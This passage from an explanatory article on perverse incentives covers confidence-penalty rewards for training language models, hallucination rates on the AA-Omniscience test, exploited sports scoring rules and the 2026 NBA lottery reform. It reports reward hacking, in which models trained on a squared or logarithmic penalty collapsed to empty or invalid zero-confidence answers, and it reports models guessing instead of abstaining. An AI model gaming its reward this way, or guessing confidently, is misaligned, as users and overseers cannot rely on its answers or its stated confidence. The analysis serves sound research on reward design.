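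Bounding the penalty makes a solution possible, but the bound must also fit the reward for a correct answer, λ. If the designer doubles the squared penalty and leaves λ at 1, the expected reward becomes 2p² − p. This is negative when p is below 50%, so nonsense again scores better than a real attempt. A logarithmic penalty is safe if the rule keeps q between 1% and 99% and λ is 5, because the penalty can then vary by less than 4.6. Even without a limit on q, raising λ to 5 confines the problem to answers with less than about a 2% chance of being correct, which may be good enough in practice.

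### Training on stated confidence

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the questions so that the model would often have reason to be unsure. The table shows accuracy and calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, on ordinary HotpotQA questions and on six datasets not used in training.

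| Training reward | HotpotQA accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy on other datasets | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness and squared penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Correctness and logarithmic penalty | 59.5% | 0.07 | 53.6% | 0.21 |
| Squared penalty only | 0% | 0.00 | 0% | 0.00 |
| Half credit for abstaining | 62.1% | 0.31 | 54% | 0.35 |

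In the first row, both calibration errors equal the share of wrong answers, as they would for a model that always claimed to be certain. Nearly all of the confidences this row's model stated were above 90%. If it answered every HotpotQA question under a 90% target, its 63% accuracy would earn an average of −2.7 points, while a model that never answered would get 0.

The squared penalty nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA with almost no loss of accuracy. In a similar experiment on mathematics problems, the error fell from 0.26 to 0.10, with accuracy at 72.7% instead of 72.9%. The comparison with correctness-only training somewhat overstates the method's benefit, because that model had never practised stating its confidence. Adding a second model trained to predict whether the first one's answers were right reduced the error on HotpotQA to 0.07 and worked as well as the new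 reward on mathematics, but it requires running two large models. The row for abstaining also comes from a harsh test, since the researchers told that model never to abstain and then asked for a confidence it had not learned to give.

Training on the squared penalty alone produced the predicted failure. The model started with good accuracy and ended up giving empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, which are perfectly calibrated but useless. Applying the penalty only to the text that discusses and states confidence, not to the answer, prevented this and kept accuracy at 62.0%.

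The logarithmic penalty caused a collapse in a small prediction task but not on HotpotQA. In the prediction task, the model sees up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and has to predict the next. With the logarithmic penalty, it learned to give the invalid answer −1 with zero confidence almost every time, and its accuracy was 0%, compared with 34.4% with the squared penalty. On HotpotQA, accuracy was 2.6 points lower with the logarithmic penalty than with the squared penalty, but the test had only 1,000 questions, so the difference could be chance. The instructions for the prediction task gave the model the option of answering −1 instead of predicting, whereas on HotpotQA it would have had to discover by itself that it could answer wrongly on purpose. That may explain why the model collapsed on only one of the tasks, though Damani and colleagues suggest only that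 collapse depends on the data and the size of the model.

*CalibraRL* (2026), a method for models that answer from retrieved documents, also combines correctness with a squared penalty, but it gives a wrong answer −1 instead of 0 before subtracting the penalty. A wrong answer therefore never earns more than −1, however low the confidence. Before the penalty, a right answer earns 2 points more than a wrong one, so the theorem's condition allows the squared penalty a weight of up to 2.

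### How often current models guess

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced a test of factual knowledge without search tools. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* describes the current scoring. The net score runs from −100 to 100, rewards correct answers, penalizes wrong ones and leaves abstentions free. Since it is zero when right and wrong answers are equally common, it corresponds to a target of 50%. A separate "hallucination rate" measures how often a model answers wrongly when it does not answer correctly:

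wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + abstentions)

OpenAI's models have improved on this rate but still guess often. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for GPT-6 Astra, both at maximum effort. In November, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol. Easy questions were dropped from the test in October, so the rise from 51% to 59% may not reflect a change in behaviour.

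Google's models guess far less. In late October, the rate was 4% for Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for the newer Gemini 4 Carbon, according to *Gemini 4 Carbon能给谷歌挽尊吗？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu. In the current Artificial Analysis ranking, Carbon's rate is also 4% at medium effort.

A model can have a high rate without guessing recklessly. Suppose it is 90% sure of each of its answers to 90 questions and abstains on another 10 because it has no idea. It will get about 81 right and 9 wrong, for a rate of 9/19, or 47%. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest net score, 67, with 79% of its answers correct. About 12% must be wrong, which gives a rate of roughly 57%, yet it is right on about 87% of the questions it tries. A model can also get a low rate by hardly ever answering. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate in the current ranking, 8%.

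Combining the hallucination rate with accuracy can even penalize a correct answer. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave accuracy on this test a weight of 8% in its overall index and "non-hallucination" a weight of 4%. Suppose non-hallucination is 100% minus the hallucination rate, and a model gets 80 of 100 questions right, gets 12 wrong and abstains on 8. Its hallucination rate is 12/20, and the two terms add 0.08 · 80 + 0.04 · 40 = 8.00 points to the index. If it answers one of those 8 questions correctly instead of abstaining, its hallucination rate rises to 12/19 and the total falls to 7.95. The net score avoids this because another correct answer always adds a point.

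## Bonus rules in football, ice hockey and figure skating

Sports rules also combine points, bonuses and thresholds into a single score. A team that has read the rules can find a new tactic within minutes, without the training runs a learning algorithm needs, as Barbados did against Grenada on 27 January 1994.

### An own goal that improved the odds

The two football teams were playing for a place in the finals of the Caribbean Cup. The organizers wanted every qualifying match to have a winner, so matches level after 90 minutes went to extra time, where the first goal ended the match and counted as two. Lenten, an economist who retells the match in a video lecture, says the rule was meant to reward teams for winning close matches.

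Only the top team in the group of three would advance. Grenada had 3 points and a goal difference of +2, while Barbados had no points and a goal difference of −1, so Barbados had to win by two goals. This was partly because Grenada's +2 came from a single extra-time goal against Puerto Rico that counted double. If it had counted once, a one-goal win would have brought Barbados level on goal difference.

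Barbados led 2–0 until Grenada scored in the 83rd minute. At 2–1, Barbados had two ways to advance. It could score again in the remaining minutes, with probability p. Or it could put the ball in its own net, hold the draw until the end of normal time, with probability h, and score first in extra time, with probability e. The own goal was the better choice if

h · e > p.

Suppose each team scores 1.5 goals per 90 minutes on average. With three minutes left, Barbados has about a 5% chance of scoring. In 30 minutes of extra time, there is a 63% chance of a goal, so Barbados has a 32% chance of scoring first. The own goal is therefore better if Barbados can hold the draw more than about 15% of the time. Even if all-out attack tripled Barbados's scoring rate for the last three minutes, the own goal would still be better if Barbados could hold the draw more than about 44% of the time.

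The table shows each team's chance of advancing under these assumptions, if a goalless extra time sends Grenada through.

| Barbados–Grenada after 90 minutes | Barbados advances | Grenada advances |
|---|---|---|
| 3–1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2–1 | 0% | 100% |
| 2–2 | 32% | 68% |
| 3–2 | 0% | 100% |
| 2–3 | 0% | 100% |

A draw was better for Barbados than a one-goal lead, so the defender Terry Sealey scored the own goal in the 87th minute. Grenada would now advance with either a 3–2 win or a 3–2 defeat, so it needed a goal at either end. Its players headed for their own net, but half the Barbados team was already there to defend it. Barbados held out and scored in the 94th minute to win 4–2.

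Counting the extra-time goal once would have removed the incentive, because an extra-time win could then never have a two-goal margin. The organizers dropped the rule after the tournament. *When Sports Rules Go Awry* (Kendall and Lenten, 2016), a survey of rules with unintended consequences, reports that five matches came under the double-goal rule and that only this one backfired so badly. FIFA, football's world governing body, did not punish Barbados, because the team was trying to get the best result the rules allowed.

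FIFA was less lenient in 1998, when an Indonesian defender deliberately scored an own goal against Thailand. Both teams had already reached the semi-finals, and the loser would face the opponent both considered easier. Indonesia was therefore trying to lose, whereas Barbados had given up a goal in order to win its match. FIFA fined each team $40,000 and banned the defender from international football for life.

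### The third point in ice hockey

The National Hockey League (NHL), the main professional league in North America, used to award two points for a win, one for a tie and none for a loss. Teams that were level after 60 minutes played five minutes of overtime, which ended when either team scored. Conceding a goal meant losing the point they already had, so many teams played cautiously. From the 1999–2000 season, the league let the overtime loser keep one point. It also reduced each side from five skaters to four in overtime to encourage attacking play. In 2005, it added a shootout, so every game that reaches overtime now has a winner.

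A game decided in regulation thus distributes two points, and a game decided later distributes three. To see how this affects a tied game, suppose a team can wait for overtime or attack. Attacking gives it a chance w of winning in regulation and a chance l of losing there, and otherwise the game still goes to overtime. If the teams are evenly matched, overtime is worth 1.5 points to each on average. Attacking pays if

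(2 − 1.5) · w > (1.5 − 0) · l, or w > 3l.

The team should therefore attack only if it is more than three times as likely to score as to concede. This ratio is quite different under other rules.

| Rule | Regulation win | Average value of overtime | Attack pays if w exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| NHL before 1999 | 2 | 1 | l |
| NHL, 1999–2004 | 2 | 1.22 | 1.6 · l |
| NHL since 2005 | 2 | 1.5 | 3 · l |
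| Three points for a regulation win, 3-2-1-0 | 3 | 1.5 | l |
| No points for losing, one for an overtime win | 2 | 0.5 | l/3 |

The second row assumes that 55.5% of overtimes end without a goal, as they did after the first reform. The league made waiting more attractive by settling these games with a shootout. The last row shows a proposal described in The Hockey News' *Examining the cases for and against the NHL's loser point*. This proposal would encourage a team to attack even if the team were twice as likely to concede as to score.

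Longley and Sankaran (2007), in *The Incentive Effects of Overtime Rules in Professional Hockey*, dispute that every team gains from defending late in a tied game. The formula also allows exceptions, since a much stronger team may be more than three times as likely as its opponent to score next.

### What hockey teams did

Abrevaya's *Fit to be Tied* (2004) treats the 1999 change as a natural experiment. Purdue News' *Purdue prof says hockey rule changes miss the goal* (2002) gives the main figures, from 7,821 regular-season games between 1995 and 2002.

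| Measure | Before the change | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Games that reached overtime | 19.8% | 22.2% |
| Overtime games that stayed tied | 71.1% | 55.5% |
| Shots on goal per overtime | 3.97 | 5.46 |

Overtime became livelier, as the league had hoped, but more games went to overtime. Ties fell from 14.1% of all games to about 12.3%, but would have fallen to 11% if the share of games going to overtime had stayed the same.

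The league had changed the points and the number of skaters together, which makes their effects hard to separate. However, its minor-league affiliate, the American Hockey League (AHL), introduced them one at a time. *Skating on Thin Ice* (Banerjee, Swinnen and Weersink, 2004) reports that the share of AHL overtimes that ended tied fell from 68% to 59% with the new points and then to 55% with fewer skaters. The points therefore seem to explain most of the extra scoring in overtime. Banerjee and colleagues also found that the share of NHL games tied after regulation rose from 20.2% to 22.6% over eight seasons, similar to the increase Abrevaya found.

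The later figures are harder to interpret. A February 2017 Press Herald report gives an overtime share of 23.6% since 2005, with a high of 25% in 2013–14, which fits the stronger incentive after 2005. But according to Pidutti (2025), in *Overtime, loser points unleashing chaos in NHL’s Season of Parity*, the share was only 20.7% in 2024–25 and then 28.1% in the first weeks of the next season, under the same points rule. Pidutti attributes the jump mainly to more evenly matched teams. Changes in the overall share are therefore weak evidence about incentives unless they coincide with a rule change.

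Comparisons within a season are more convincing. Defending Big D's *Dallas Stars Daily Links* quotes an analysis by the statistics site FiveThirtyEight that estimates how many goals teams should score from the distance and location of their shots. From the 15th to the 55th minute, the estimates were almost identical for tied games and one-goal games. In the last five minutes, they rose in one-goal games and fell in tied ones. The rise would be expected when a team is desperate to equalize, but the fall suggests that both sides in a tied game are protecting the point.

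The league has two conferences, and teams compete for playoff places within their own, so giving an extra point to a team from the other conference does little harm to a team's own playoff chances. *Inefficiencies in the National Hockey League Points System* (2015) reports that several teams respond to this incentive. The FiveThirtyEight analysis also found that overtime games became more common about two thirds of the way through the season, whereas under the old rule their share fell late in the season. In the Press Herald article, Tampa Bay coach Jon Cooper said he was completely sure that both teams played for the point when a game between conferences was tied late.

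### Three points for a regulation win

The obvious fix is to award a total of three points in every game. A regulation win earns 3 points, an overtime or shootout win 2, an overtime or shootout loss 1, and a regulation loss 0. Evenly matched teams then no longer gain anything on average by waiting for overtime.

Banerjee and colleagues nevertheless conclude that this rule would reduce the incentive to defend without removing it. Their conclusion seems to rest on a payoff error. They subtract one from the league points, so overtime is worth 0.5, a regulation win 2 and a regulation loss −1, but their formula uses −2 for the loss. With the correct figure, a team that attacks stands to gain or lose 1.5 points. Their theorem for the pre-1999 rule then applies, and it implies that teams attack whenever attacking gives them the better chance of scoring first.

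In 2006–07 the Swiss league copied the NHL's overtime rules but awarded three points for a regulation win. Franck and Theiler (2008) report in *One for sure or three maybe* that data from both leagues support two predictions, that the NHL's rules send more games to overtime and that the third point for a regulation win counteracts this.

*Bradley-Terry Modeling with Multiple Game Outcomes with Applications to College Hockey* (2021) notes that international competitions have used the 3-2-1-0 system since 2006. Pidutti lists the Professional Women's Hockey League in North America among the system's users, and Elite Prospects, a hockey statistics site, lists Sweden's top league. The NHL has kept its own rule, and Carolina still got a point for losing to Montreal in overtime in November 2026 (Martin, 2026, *Hurricanes Earn Point Despite 2-1 Overtime Loss to Canadiens*). Regulation wins help to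 separate NHL teams that finish level on points. Forget (2026), in *Tiebreaker*, points out this small advantage to Montreal's supporters after only one of the team's first four wins came in regulation.

The league may not see the side effect as a failure. Its commissioner, Gary Bettman, said in 2017 that he was content with the close standings and with about a quarter of games going to overtime. The point for losing in overtime keeps weaker teams within reach of the playoffs, which can keep supporters interested late in the season even though the rule makes the last minutes of games duller.

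### Late jumps in figure skating

In figure skating, each jump has a base value, and judges add or subtract points for execution. The International Skating Union used to raise the base value of every jump in the second half of a programme by 10%. Jumping on tired legs is harder, and the bonus gave skaters a reason not to do all their jumps at the start.

The rule did not limit how many jumps could earn the bonus, however, so a skater could score even higher by saving all of them for the second half. At the 2018 Winter Olympics, Alina Zagitova of Russia did this in both her short programme and her free skate. She beat her teammate Evgenia Medvedeva to the gold medal by 1.31 points. Critics complained that skaters spent the first half of such a programme just waiting to jump.

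Zagitova's free skate had seven jumping passes, each a single jump or a combination, with base values totalling 46.1 points, to which the bonus added 4.61. Her first two passes, a triple Lutz worth 6.0 and a double Axel–triple toe loop worth 7.6, accounted for 1.36 of that bonus. If she had done just these two before the halfway mark, equally well, she would have finished 0.05 points behind Medvedeva.

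From the 2018–19 season, the skating union limited the bonus to the last jumping pass of the short programme and the last three of the free skate, provided they came in the second half. A skater with seven passes in the free skate could now do four of them early without losing any points. This removed the incentive to leave the first half without jumps, while still rewarding difficult jumps at the end.

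The limit also made it more important which jumps came last. Under the scale introduced that season, each grade of execution was worth 10% of the base value, or of the hardest jump's value in a combination. The late bonus for a single jump therefore equaled one grade. A triple Lutz–triple toe loop had a base value of 5.9 + 4.2 = 10.1, so doing it late added 1.01 points, while a grade was worth only 0.59. Moving the combination to the end raised the score even if fatigue lowered the execution mark by one and a half grades.

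A quadruple jump was a riskier choice. Suppose a clean quadruple toe loop, with a base value of 9.5, earned two extra grades, or 1.90 points. A fall cost five grades, or 4.75 points, and a further one-point deduction. The late bonus was 0.95, so moving the jump to the end paid only if it raised the risk of falling by less than

0.95 / (1.90 + 4.75 + 1) = 12 percentage points.

The effect of the limit is hard to isolate by comparing programmes from before and after 2018, because the skating union made other changes at the same time that also affected which jumps were worth doing and when. It widened the execution scale from three grades in each direction to five, and cut 30 seconds and one jumping pass from the men's free skate.

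### How common such failures are

Kendall and Lenten's survey describes dozens of rules that went wrong, but it can't give a failure rate because it doesn't count the rules that worked. The number of rules that could have gone wrong is large. Australia's main football league alone made 51 rule changes in the two decades after it set up a rules committee in 1994.

How often such rules fail also depends on what counts as a failure. Csató (2017), in *Was Zidane honest or well-informed?*, knew of only two football matches in which a team deliberately scored an own goal because of strange incentives, one involving Barbados and the other Indonesia. The hockey rule never produced anything so absurd, but a 2.4-percentage-point increase in the share of games going to overtime amounts to nearly 30 games a season. A threshold that many teams approach every night can do more total harm than one that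 matters once in a tournament, and the harm is much harder to notice.

Kendall and Lenten associate undesirable outcomes with rules meant to make games more exciting and rules meant to guarantee a winner or a predictable length. Football's golden goal rule had both aims. FIFA introduced sudden death in extra time to avoid penalty shootouts, but teams scored less in extra time and more matches went to shootouts. Kendall and Lenten attribute this to teams no longer being able to recover from conceding. That can't be the whole explanation, because scoring first also became more valuable, as it now won the match. For the rule to discourage attacking, teams would also have to think that attacking raised their chance of conceding more than their chance of scoring.

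Perverse incentives are also likely when teams know exactly which result they need. At the 1982 World Cup, Algeria had finished its group matches a day before West Germany met Austria. A West German win by one or two goals would send both European teams to the next round. West Germany scored after ten minutes, and neither team made much effort for the remaining 80. FIFA responded by scheduling the last two matches in each group at the same time.

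That repair keeps teams from knowing the result of the other match, but sometimes they don't need to know it. Before Denmark played Sweden at the 2004 European Championship, both knew that a 2–2 draw would put them through whatever Italy did in the other match. If the three teams finished level on points, the tie-break would first compare their results against each other, and Italy had already played both. The match ended 2–2, and both teams denied colluding. Kendall and Lenten suggest using overall goal difference first, which would have made Italy's last result relevant, but warn that this might create other problems.

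Some rules make a team's reward depend on where its opponent finishes. In the qualifiers for the 1996 European Championship, the six best second-placed teams advanced directly, while two others met in a play-off. The organizers compared the second-placed teams without counting their matches against the bottom two teams in each group of six. Csató shows how this affected France, which was leading Israel 2–0 in the 89th minute of its last match and was certain to finish second.

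| Final score | Israel finishes | France's points that count | France's goals that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| France 2–0 Israel | Fifth | 10 | 8 for, 2 against |
| France 2–2 Israel | Fourth | 10 | 9 for, 3 against |

A French win would push Israel into fifth place and remove both of France's matches against Israel from the comparison. A 2–2 draw would lift Israel above Poland, so the matches against Poland would be ignored instead. France would then have the same points and goal difference as after a win, but one more goal. Goals scored were the next tie-break, so France would have ranked higher by scoring two own goals. It did not do so, and the higher ranking would not have changed whether it qualified directly.

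This type of failure can arise even when every part of the rule looks reasonable. *How to design a multi-stage tournament when some results are carried over?* (2017) describes a proof by Dagaev and Sonin that qualification systems combining several league and knockout tournaments often reward a team for doing worse. Losing to get an easier opponent or a better draft position is a related problem. At the 2012 Olympics, officials disqualified eight badminton players for trying to lose group matches to get a better knockout draw.

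### Bonuses that change play for the better

Bonuses near a threshold can also work as intended. Many rugby competitions award an extra league point for scoring several tries or losing narrowly. Kendall and Lenten cite a study of the last eight minutes of Super Rugby matches, which found that such bonuses changed tactics in ways the organizers wanted.

The narrow-loss bonus can still discourage a team from trying to avoid defeat. In 1995, Otago trailed Auckland by seven points near the end of a match and got a penalty close to the goal line. A converted try would have earned seven points and a draw, but Otago chose to kick for three points, which would reduce the defeat to four, inside the six-point limit for the bonus.

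If a draw was worth two league points and the bonus one, an unconverted try would earn Otago one point for the bonus and a converted try two for the draw. Going for the try would therefore earn t · (1 + c) points on average, where t is the chance of scoring it and c the chance of converting it. With a 95% chance of making the kick and a 70% chance of converting a try, the try was the better choice only if t exceeded 56%.

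Effort also depends on what a bonus rewards. *Effort of rugby teams according to the bonus point system* (2019) models one bonus for scoring at least four tries and another for scoring at least three more tries than the opponent. Both produce more effort than no bonus, and the second produces the most. A team keeps the four-try bonus once it has earned it but can lose the other if the opponent scores, so both sides have a reason to keep trying.

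Football leagues have instead raised the reward for a win from two points to three, while a draw still earns each team one. By the hockey calculation, a level team should then attack if its chance of scoring is more than half its chance of conceding. But a team in the lead also has more to lose and may defend harder. *Encouraging offensive play* (2025) reviews the evidence and finds it mixed. One study of the German league found no increase in goals or in decisive matches.

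*The Science and Mythology of Sports Rankings* (2026), which examines American college sports, discusses capping the winning margin that counts toward a team's ranking. A cap can restrain teams that would otherwise humiliate weak opponents to improve their ranking. A cap that is too low discards useful information about team strength, while one that is too high still gives a team that has already won a reason to run up the score. The paper recommends choosing the cap by testing it on results and reviewing it regularly.

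## The NBA draft lottery and its 2026 reform

In basketball, the incentive to lose can last for months. The National Basketball Association (NBA), North America's main professional league, holds an annual draft in which its 30 teams take turns choosing young players. Weak teams choose early so that they can catch up. Each team has only five players on the court, so one star can transform it. Before the 2025 draft, which had an exceptional prospect, an unnamed executive valued the first pick at $500 million to $1 billion, according to Boardroom. A team with no hope of a title can therefore gain by losing on purpose, or "tanking."

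### Odds and guarantees before the reform

The league uses a lottery for the top picks to weaken this incentive. Before 2019, the team with the worst record had a 25% chance of the first pick, and the next two had 19.9% and 15.6%, according to CBS Sports (2026). From 2019 to 2026, the three worst teams each had a 14% chance. The odds fell with each place after those three, from 12.5% for the fourth-worst team to 3% for the tenth-worst.

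The lottery covered only the first four picks. The rest of the 14 teams that had missed the playoffs then chose in order of record, worst first, so no team could fall more than four places, and the worst team picked fifth at the latest. Teams tanked for this guarantee as well as for the first pick, according to FanSided's *NBA Draft Lottery odds today put Rockets in control* (2026).

In 2025–26, the guarantee gave Utah a reason to aim for the fourth-worst place in the lottery order. Utah had traded its pick to another team but would keep it if it landed in the top eight, which that place guaranteed. Utah tied with Sacramento for fourth-worst, won the coin flip and ended up with the second pick, while Sacramento, which had tried to win, got the seventh.

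The league fined Utah $500,000 for keeping two top players out of the fourth quarter of two games, though Utah won one of them. It fined Indiana $100,000, according to Bellus's *How will the new NBA lottery rules affect tanking and team totals?* (2026). If the first pick is worth $500 million, Utah's fine offsets only a 0.1-percentage-point increase in the chance of getting it.

For the first time, five teams won fewer than 18% of their games after the All-Star break in February, according to the Associated Press' *NBA's board of governors passes anti-tanking changes to draft lottery process*. CBS Sports found in April 2026 that nine of the ten teams about to miss the postseason could credibly be accused of tanking. It blamed the 2019 odds for giving the eighth- or ninth-worst team more reason to fall to fifth- or sixth-worst.

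The lottery odds only partly support this. Falling from eighth-worst to fifth-worst raised the chance of the first pick by 6 percentage points under the earlier odds but only 4.5 under the 2019 odds. Falling from tenth-worst to seventh-worst did become more rewarding, as the gain rose from 3.2 points to 4.5. Defector's *The NBA’s Lottery Reform Proposal Will Change, But Not Eliminate, Tanking* emphasizes the strong 2026 draft class, which probably mattered too.

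### Two balls for the worst teams, three for the next

On 28 May 2026, the team owners approved a new lottery for the 2027, 2028 and 2029 drafts, reportedly by 29 votes to 1. It depends partly on the play-in, a short tournament before the playoffs. In each conference of 15 teams, the top six go straight to the playoffs, and the next four compete for two more places. The seventh-placed team plays the eighth, and the winner takes one place. The loser then plays the winner of a game between the ninth and tenth for the other place.

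The new lottery decides the first 16 picks.

| Finish | Teams | Balls each | Chance of first pick | Average pick | Latest pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three worst records | 3 | 2 | 5.4% | 8 | 12th |
| Other teams that miss the play-in | 7 | 3 | 8.1% | 7.5 | 16th |
| Ninth and tenth in each conference | 4 | 2 | 5.4% | 9 | 16th |
| Losers of the games between seventh and eighth | 2 | 1 | 2.7% | 11.5 | 16th |

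There are 3·2 + 7·3 + 4·2 + 2·1 = 37 balls, so each gives a 2.7% chance of the first pick. The average picks, here rounded to the nearest half, come from a Forbes analysis reposted by ASFN Admin as *How The NBA’s New Draft Lottery Changes The Incentives Around Tanking*. Play-in teams keep their balls even if they reach the playoffs, so two teams get both a playoff place and a lottery pick every year.

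The three worst teams lose a ball but can't pick later than 12th. This guarantee protects teams that are simply bad, but it also removes much of the penalty for finishing there. To see how much, consider the lottery without it. A team with a balls comes out before a team with b balls with probability a / (a + b). A team's average pick is 1 plus the sum of these probabilities for the other 15 teams:

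- With two balls: 1 + 7·(3/5) + 6·(1/2) + 2·(1/3) = 8.9
- With three balls: 1 + 6·(1/2) + 7·(2/5) + 2·(1/4) = 7.3

Without the guarantee, the missing ball would cost a team 1.6 places on average. With it, the cost is only about half a place.

The reform also prevents a team's pick from being first two years in a row or in the top five three years in a row. These limits count the 2025 and 2026 drafts and still apply if the team trades the pick away. Utah picked fifth in 2025 and second in 2026, so its 2027 pick can be sixth at best. Memphis, which has the right to the best of three teams' 2027 picks, including Utah's, cast the only vote against the reform, and Hoops Rumors links that vote to the limit on Utah's pick. theScore's *7 takeaways and questions about NBA lottery reform* objects that the limit punishes Memphis for Utah's losing, and that Utah, having traded the pick, no longer had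 a reason to lose games to improve it.

The limits also raise every other team's odds. On the standings of 12 November 2026, Utah had two balls that could not win the first pick, and Washington, which won the 2026 lottery, had three. That left 32 of the 37 balls, so any other team with three balls had a 9.4% chance of the first pick instead of 8.1%.

### Where losing pays now

The table shows what a team gains or gives up under the standard odds by finishing on the lower side of each border. It assumes each team has a 50% chance of winning any play-in game, so the seventh and eighth teams reach the playoffs 75% of the time and the ninth and tenth 25%. The last column assumes the first pick is worth $500 million and ignores the value of all other picks.

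| Step down | Chance of first pick, points | Chance of playoffs, points | Pays if a playoff place is worth less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sixth to seventh in the conference | +1.4 | −25 | $27 million |
| Seventh to eighth | 0 | 0 | |
| Losing to the other of these two instead of winning | +2.7 | −50 | $27 million |
| Eighth to ninth | +4.1 | −50 | $41 million |
| Ninth to tenth | 0 | 0 | |
| Tenth to 11th | +2.7 | −25 | $54 million |
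| 11th to fourth-worst in the league | 0 | 0 | |
| Fourth-worst to third-worst | −2.7 | 0 | Never |

Losing more games no longer helps teams at the bottom of the standings get the first pick. Falling from tenth-worst to third-worst used to raise a team's chance of getting it from 3% to 14%, but now lowers that chance from 8.1% to 5.4%. Further losses between those two positions don't change the odds.

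The strongest incentive to lose is now at the edge of the play-in, between 10th and 11th in the conference. Under the old odds, a 10th-placed team typically had a 2% chance of the first pick if it missed the playoffs and none if it reached them, or about 1.5% on average. Dropping to 11th raised this to about 3%, a gain of 1.5 percentage points. The reform increased the gain to 2.7 points. The drop also improves the average pick by about one and a half places, so it is more attractive than it appears from the last column.

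A playoff place earned through the play-in guarantees only two home games in the first round. If those games were its only value, each would have to be worth $27 million to make tenth place as good as 11th. But the $500 million estimate was for an exceptional prospect. If the first pick is worth $100 million, a playoff place worth more than $11 million would make tenth place better. Owners may also value the playoffs for reasons other than ticket sales, such as keeping supporters interested.

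theScore argues that supporters of a team in the game between seventh and eighth should want it to lose. Only nine of 86 seventh seeds have ever won a playoff series and none has won the title, whereas the loser gets a lottery ball and may still reach the playoffs. This gives too little weight to the fact that the loser has to win another game to get there. theScore itself doubts that a team would lose on purpose, because the players would refuse and the owner would not want to risk the playoff revenue.

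The reform therefore moves the main reward for losing up the standings and makes it smaller. A middling team could once gain more than ten points by collapsing completely, and now it can gain about three. However, a team in tenth place may need only one or two extra losses to gain those three, and resting a tired player for a week is much harder to identify as tanking than losing for two months.

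Teams had already dropped out of the play-in race for a different reason. Dallas did so in 2023 to keep a pick it would otherwise have owed to another team. The reform removes part of this incentive by banning trades in which a team keeps its pick only if the pick falls in a range ending between 12th and 15th.

The lottery can also affect decisions long before the final week. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) questions why Philadelphia should overpay a player for a few more wins when those wins could leave it with a worse pick. A team that reasons this way can choose a weaker roster while still trying to win every game.

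### The league's case and the critics' case

Commissioner Adam Silver had promised to fix tanking, and the new odds remove the reward for its most extreme form. Late-season games between weak teams should improve if both want to stay out of the bottom three. The league can now also lower a tanking team's odds or move its pick, a much more serious threat than a $500,000 fine. The owners limited their risk by letting the system expire after three drafts unless they renew it.

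The main objection is that the reform takes help away from teams that need it. The worst team used to be certain of a top-five pick and now has a 28% chance of one. Its average pick has dropped from 3.7 to 8. CBS Sports' *NBA Draft Lottery reform winners and losers* argues that this is hardest on teams in small markets, which can rarely attract stars in other ways. Cleveland finished in the bottom three in each of the first three seasons after LeBron James left in 2010, and CBS Sports attributes this to losing the player the team was built around, not to tanking. Under the new rules, such a team could stay at the bottom for years.

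This drawback is hard to avoid as long as the draft order depends on the win–loss record. A rule that helps teams with bad records also rewards teams for making their records worse. Flattening the odds reduces both effects. It also spreads good picks to teams that need them less, including strong teams that own other teams' picks. CBS Sports names San Antonio and Oklahoma City, the two best teams in the Western Conference, as the biggest winners from the reform.

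Another objection is that teams will aim for a different place in the standings. Bleacher Report predicts that in years with outstanding prospects, teams will try to finish between fourth- and tenth-worst. It also warns that a strong team could fall to the middle because of injuries, tank for a couple of weeks and win the first pick. This is possible, but such a team would have only an 8.1% chance of getting it, and would give up a playoff run, which is worth more to a strong team than to a weak one.

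theScore doubts that the reform was necessary at all. The 2027 and 2028 draft classes look weaker than that of 2026, and some of the worst offenders, including Utah and Washington, had already prepared to compete. Tanking would probably have declined somewhat without any change to the odds.

### Forecasts and the first weeks of 2026–27

Most forecasters expected the reform to reduce tanking without ending it. In April, Cato thought it should work (*The NBA has a radical anti-tanking plan*, 2026). In October, Ziller predicted that tanking would shift to teams that could reach the play-in but preferred to miss it (*Watching for drop-outs*, 2026). Bellus noted that bookmakers' forecasts of each team's wins suggested a more even season. The analyst John Hollinger expected a much smaller incentive to lose, with a few odd exceptions, some involving teams that don't control their own first-round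 pick, according to Amico (*NBA’s new lottery gives teams reason to compete*, 2026).

The early signs are mildly encouraging. With an eighth of the season gone, Bennett (2026) wrote in *NBA's anti-tanking rules are showcasing a bigger problem in the league* that the new odds might be working but that it was too early to tell. On 1 December, Engelmann (2026) wrote in *The Lottery Math That Could Shut Down the NBA Trade Deadline* that more teams seemed to be trying to win than in recent years. Engelmann also called 11th in the conference the best place to finish, which fits the calculation above if a playoff place isn't worth too much.

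The trade market may be changing too. The reporter Jake Fischer, quoted in Orlando Magic Daily's *New NBA lottery system may give Orlando Magic an unexpected advantage* (2026), says teams fear that weak teams will keep good players they would once have traded away, because they want to stay out of the bottom three. The new odds should encourage this, but in mid-November, months before the February trade deadline, it was still only a concern about what teams might do.

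Win–loss records so far are weak evidence of the reform's effect. Utah had the worst start, with 1 win in 12 games, but it doesn't control its 2027 pick, so it has almost nothing to gain in the draft by losing. More importantly, the worst tanking in 2025–26 came after the All-Star break, when teams knew roughly where they would finish. The comparable part of this season runs from February to 11 April 2027. Even if fewer teams collapse then, the weaker draft class could be part of the reason. A more specific test is whether teams near tenth place start resting healthy players in the last weeks, since the reform made that more rewarding and a collapse to the bottom less rewarding.

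## Checking a reward on paper: the example of driving

A reward function can be checked for perverse incentives before training, just as anyone with the NBA's new lottery odds could work out before the season where losing would help a team. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) developed eight checks in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* and applied them to 19 published studies of reinforcement learning for self-driving cars. For ten of the studies, they reconstructed the reward in detail, mostly by writing to the researchers.

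| Check | What to look for |
|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Points for a way of driving instead of for results |
| Preference order | Two outcomes that the reward ranks the opposite way from people |
| Indifference points | More tolerance of risk than people would accept |
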